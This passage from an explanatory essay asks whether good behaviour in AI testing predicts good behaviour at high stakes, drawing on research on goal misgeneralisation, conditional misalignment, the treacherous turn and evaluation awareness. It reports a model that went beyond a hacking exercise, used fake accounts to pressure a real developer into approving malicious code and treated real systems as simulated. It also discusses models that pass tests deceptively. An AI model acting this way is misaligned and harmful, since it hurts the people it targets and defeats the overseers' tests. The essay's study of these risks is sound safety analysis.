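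Verma likewise argues that AI's capabilities have grown faster than the ability to detect a loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, given the right investment and policy. Much of that investment would have to come from the companies whose precautions the two had overestimated.

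## What a passed test shows about later behaviour

Even if an organisation tests a system before trusting it, notices every failure and honestly tries to fix each one, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim still depends on the transfer premise, that good behaviour at low stakes predicts good behaviour at high stakes. People often reason this way about each other. A bank that promotes a clerk for handling small sums honestly is usually right to do so. AI-risk writers doubt that the same reasoning works for AI, and some of their doubts apply even if the system is not deceitful.

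### A coin that never moved

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. In the classic demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

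The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it was heading for the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They think it may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because an agent that stays capable can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

A program generated each training level, so the levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" therefore required exactly the same moves, and a tester could have run a thousand of those levels without learning which goal the agent had. One level with the coin in the middle would have been far more useful.

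More varied training can reduce this problem. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Staged access seems to offer similar variety, because each new job puts the system in situations that the last one didn't include. Developers can then train on whatever goes wrong, much as the self-driving companies did.

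But it is hard to say in advance how much variety is enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within larger and larger regions around that corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers also knew which feature to vary because they had set up the misleading pattern themselves, whereas someone testing an office assistant has to guess.

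### Faults that survive a redesign

Language models can have a similar problem, and attempts to fix it can make it harder to see. Earlier research found that a model trained on examples of insecure code may start misbehaving in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried this on two OpenAI models. They asked the models ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then the same questions with an instruction to format the answer like code.

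| Share of misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, at every mix up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Code-style format, 20% insecure code in the mix | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code-style format, 90% insecure code in the mix | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A tester who used only the ordinary questions would have passed all of these models. The cue doesn't have to involve code, either. After training on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

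Another experiment bears directly on the response premise. The researchers trained models on insecure code and then, as a developer might after noticing the fault, trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard test, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code. A developer who reran that test would have thought the redesign had worked. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers reported the same pattern in 2025 in a model trained further on human feedback.

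These experiments were small and artificial, and the remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. The researchers attribute the results to models learning behaviour tied to particular cues, which doesn't require any intention to fool a tester. Over-literalness could presumably work the same way. A robot might interpret its owner sensibly in conversation and take instructions too literally only when they look like the scored exercises on which it learned to do so.

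### The test nobody can run

A tester could try thousands of formats and topics, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that nobody can safely test whether an AI would turn down a real chance to seize power. The test would have to give the AI that chance, and if the AI took it, there would be no second attempt. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because developers have to infer how an AI will behave in dangerous situations from how it behaves in safe ones.

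Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon without a safe way to practise the whole mission. Researchers can also study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person, by running it through an enormous range of situations and changing one detail at a time. They can look at how its behaviour changes between two kinds of safe situation, and use that to predict how it will change in a dangerous one. An AI that cheats on its tasks also won't necessarily try to take over the world.

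He also thinks the problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer tests are safe to run. An AI that is superb at hacking is dangerous in an ordinary test environment, as the break-ins of 2026 showed on a small scale.

The missing test matters less for the system Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind than for others. At the top of the ladder, nobody can switch the system off any more. This gives a robot that simply misunderstands requests no reason to behave differently. It would have misunderstood them at every lower level too, so a long record of sensible behaviour is good evidence of how it will behave at the top. But a robot that has a different goal, and has behaved well because its owner could switch it off, may change once its owner no longer can.

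### Systems that outgrow their tests

Staged access also assumes that the system given the important job is the one that passed the tests. If a hospital spends a year testing a model, the developer may have replaced that model by the time the hospital has strong evidence about it. Customers also don't always make a new decision about whether to trust the replacement, because a developer can change the model inside a product that already has access to their files.

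The AI Futures Project expects this problem to become extreme. In 2025, its members predicted that within two to ten years AI would be improving AI, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next. They forecast a smooth curve that becomes very steep, rather than a sudden leap. A capability jump in this sense is a gain so large that tests of the earlier system are a poor guide to the new one. On a steep curve, capabilities rise that much whenever testing takes long enough.

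Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI development already relies heavily on AI and that this role would probably keep growing gradually. They also argued that slow adoption would delay the effects of any sudden progress in the laboratory. The second argument is reasonable for a new product, but it is less reassuring when a new model replaces one already in use.

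The best-measured recent jump in AI capability is in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. It was less clear whether the model was also much better at finding weaknesses, because companies were spending far more on the search at the same time. In the heavily audited program curl, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

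Some people had concluded from early results that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that some of those results came from an unfinished version of the model, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and that several of the benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the two models. A test result could therefore be out of date before the model reached its first users. Epoch AI's later analysis, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also jumped well above the earlier trend.

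These were gains in ability, and they don't show that either model's goals had changed. People also noticed them. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme to secure important software, and both companies restricted access to their models' full hacking abilities, which is roughly how staged access is supposed to work. But a test showing that one model can't break out is soon out of date if the next version can.

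Whether jumps will become more common depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders can't easily check such conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

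Narayanan and Kapoor now take the possibility more seriously than a reader of their 2025 essay might expect. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards AI that automates AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where a computer can check the answer, on which AI has improved fast. In their first experiments, they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

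That is good evidence that AI can't yet replace a research team. It is weaker evidence about how fast labs can develop new models, because much of a lab's work is checkable, such as making code run faster, and AI could speed up that work without writing a publishable paper. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

### Systems that pass on purpose

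Bostrom answered an argument very like Narayanan and Kapoor's in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a period in which AI systems cause accidents, engineers improve them, and the smarter systems turn out to be safer. People in this scenario conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they trust the next system with more. He warned that this conclusion could fail in a "treacherous turn", when an AI that cooperated while weak stops cooperating once it is strong enough to get its way. Such an AI would have an excellent record beforehand, because it would understand that a bad one would get it shut down.

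A store robot that can't understand its owner will fail a test sooner or later. In deceptive alignment, the robot understands its owner but has a different goal, which gives it a reason to pass. Its pass may therefore be part of the deception instead of evidence that it will behave well later.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose developers produce 10,000 candidate systems, of which 6,000 are aligned, 3,000 are over-literal and 1,000 are strategic deceivers. Each system takes 20 independent tests. An over-literal system has a 70 per cent chance of passing any one test, while aligned systems and deceivers always pass. The chance that an over-literal system passes all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so only two or three of the 3,000 get through, making up about 0.03 per cent of the survivors. This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a catastrophically literal AI would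 fail testing before deployment.

All 1,000 deceivers also pass. Their share rises from 10 per cent of the candidates to about 14 per cent of the systems that pass, because the tests remove over-literal systems but no deceivers. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The same would be true of non-deceptive systems, such as the CoinRun agent, if the tests never distinguished the goal they had learned from the intended one.

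Now suppose that each test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a deceiver. The chance of escaping all 20 is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so about 122 deceivers remain and make up about 2 per cent of the survivors. Repeating even a weak test can therefore expose most deceivers, which is the strongest argument for calling deception an engineering problem.

The result depends heavily on the tests being independent. If all 20 have the same blind spot, a deceiver that escapes one will escape the rest. In the worst case, 900 deceivers remain and make up 13 per cent of the survivors, almost the same share as with no detection. Even 2 per cent, though acceptable for a shopping robot, is too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

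### Whether models know when people are testing them

The most obvious weakness that tests share is that a model may be able to tell it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises tests in general could behave well in every one of them.

A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to rule out that a model behaves well in a test because it knows it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model a hacking exercise with its safeguards off and its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)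 reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models could have been better trained, or they could have known they were being evaluated.

Both explanations fit the same test results. If training improved the models, their good behaviour should carry over to real work, at least to some extent, but it might not if they had only become better at recognising tests.

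Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In the incident described earlier, Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems while maintaining that they were simulated. A model that behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is real might be more careful with a power grid it knew was real. But the test would not have measured how the model behaves when it believes the consequences are real, and such a model could also mistake a real situation for a simulation.

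Among the limitations listed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The company still considers severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely in the models the report covers.

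METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), mostly agreed with the conclusion, but not with all of the reasons for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they said the risk of catastrophe from the models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

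The transfer premise depends a good deal on why a system is safe. If the system has good goals, its record may still be some evidence of how it will behave once it is more capable, but a record that reflects only its inability to do much harm becomes less reassuring as it improves, and eventually offers no reassurance.

### How good detection could become

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they think defenders have advantages too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that better AI also improves the detection of deception, that developers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and that many defences lie outside the system. They admit that the usefulness of examining the internals depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in tools for understanding it.

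Examining the model's internal workings is the most promising of these, because it could make the tests more independent. Those workings might still reveal deception in a model that recognises every behavioural test. The outer defences could still restrain an undetected deceptive model, but in its own report Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its protections would prevent catastrophic harm from pervasive, undetected misalignment.

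David Wheaton argues that deceivers will be rare to begin with, and puts the chance of deceptive alignment by default below 1 per cent. He says a model would become deceptive only if it cared about the distant future and understood its own training before it had learned to pursue what its developers want. Because language models learn early what people want, training can teach them to pursue it before they have any reason to deceive. If only 100 of the 10,000 candidates in the example were deceivers and 6,900 were aligned, deceivers would be about 1.4 per cent of the survivors, even if testing caught none of them.

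Wheaton's argument is persuasive for a model whose training rewards what people actually want. It is less persuasive when developers later train a model for a long time on crude scores, because by then the model may have learned a lot about how they train and test it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on the absence of deception.

They went further in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both groups agree that on the current path AIs will continue to be misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". The *AI 2027* group concedes that, until AI can do virtually everything people can, industries will hand over tasks gradually as they become convinced it is reliable, while Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an industry's confidence in an AI isn't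 enough to show that it is reliable.

The statement doesn't contradict the paperclip passage, since a system can be misaligned without being over-literal. But if you accept the statement, it is hard to be very confident in the transfer premise. Its signatories recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. They also agree that current AIs shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems. Under that advice, even a system that has passed all its tests should work within limits strict enough to contain one that passed by deception.
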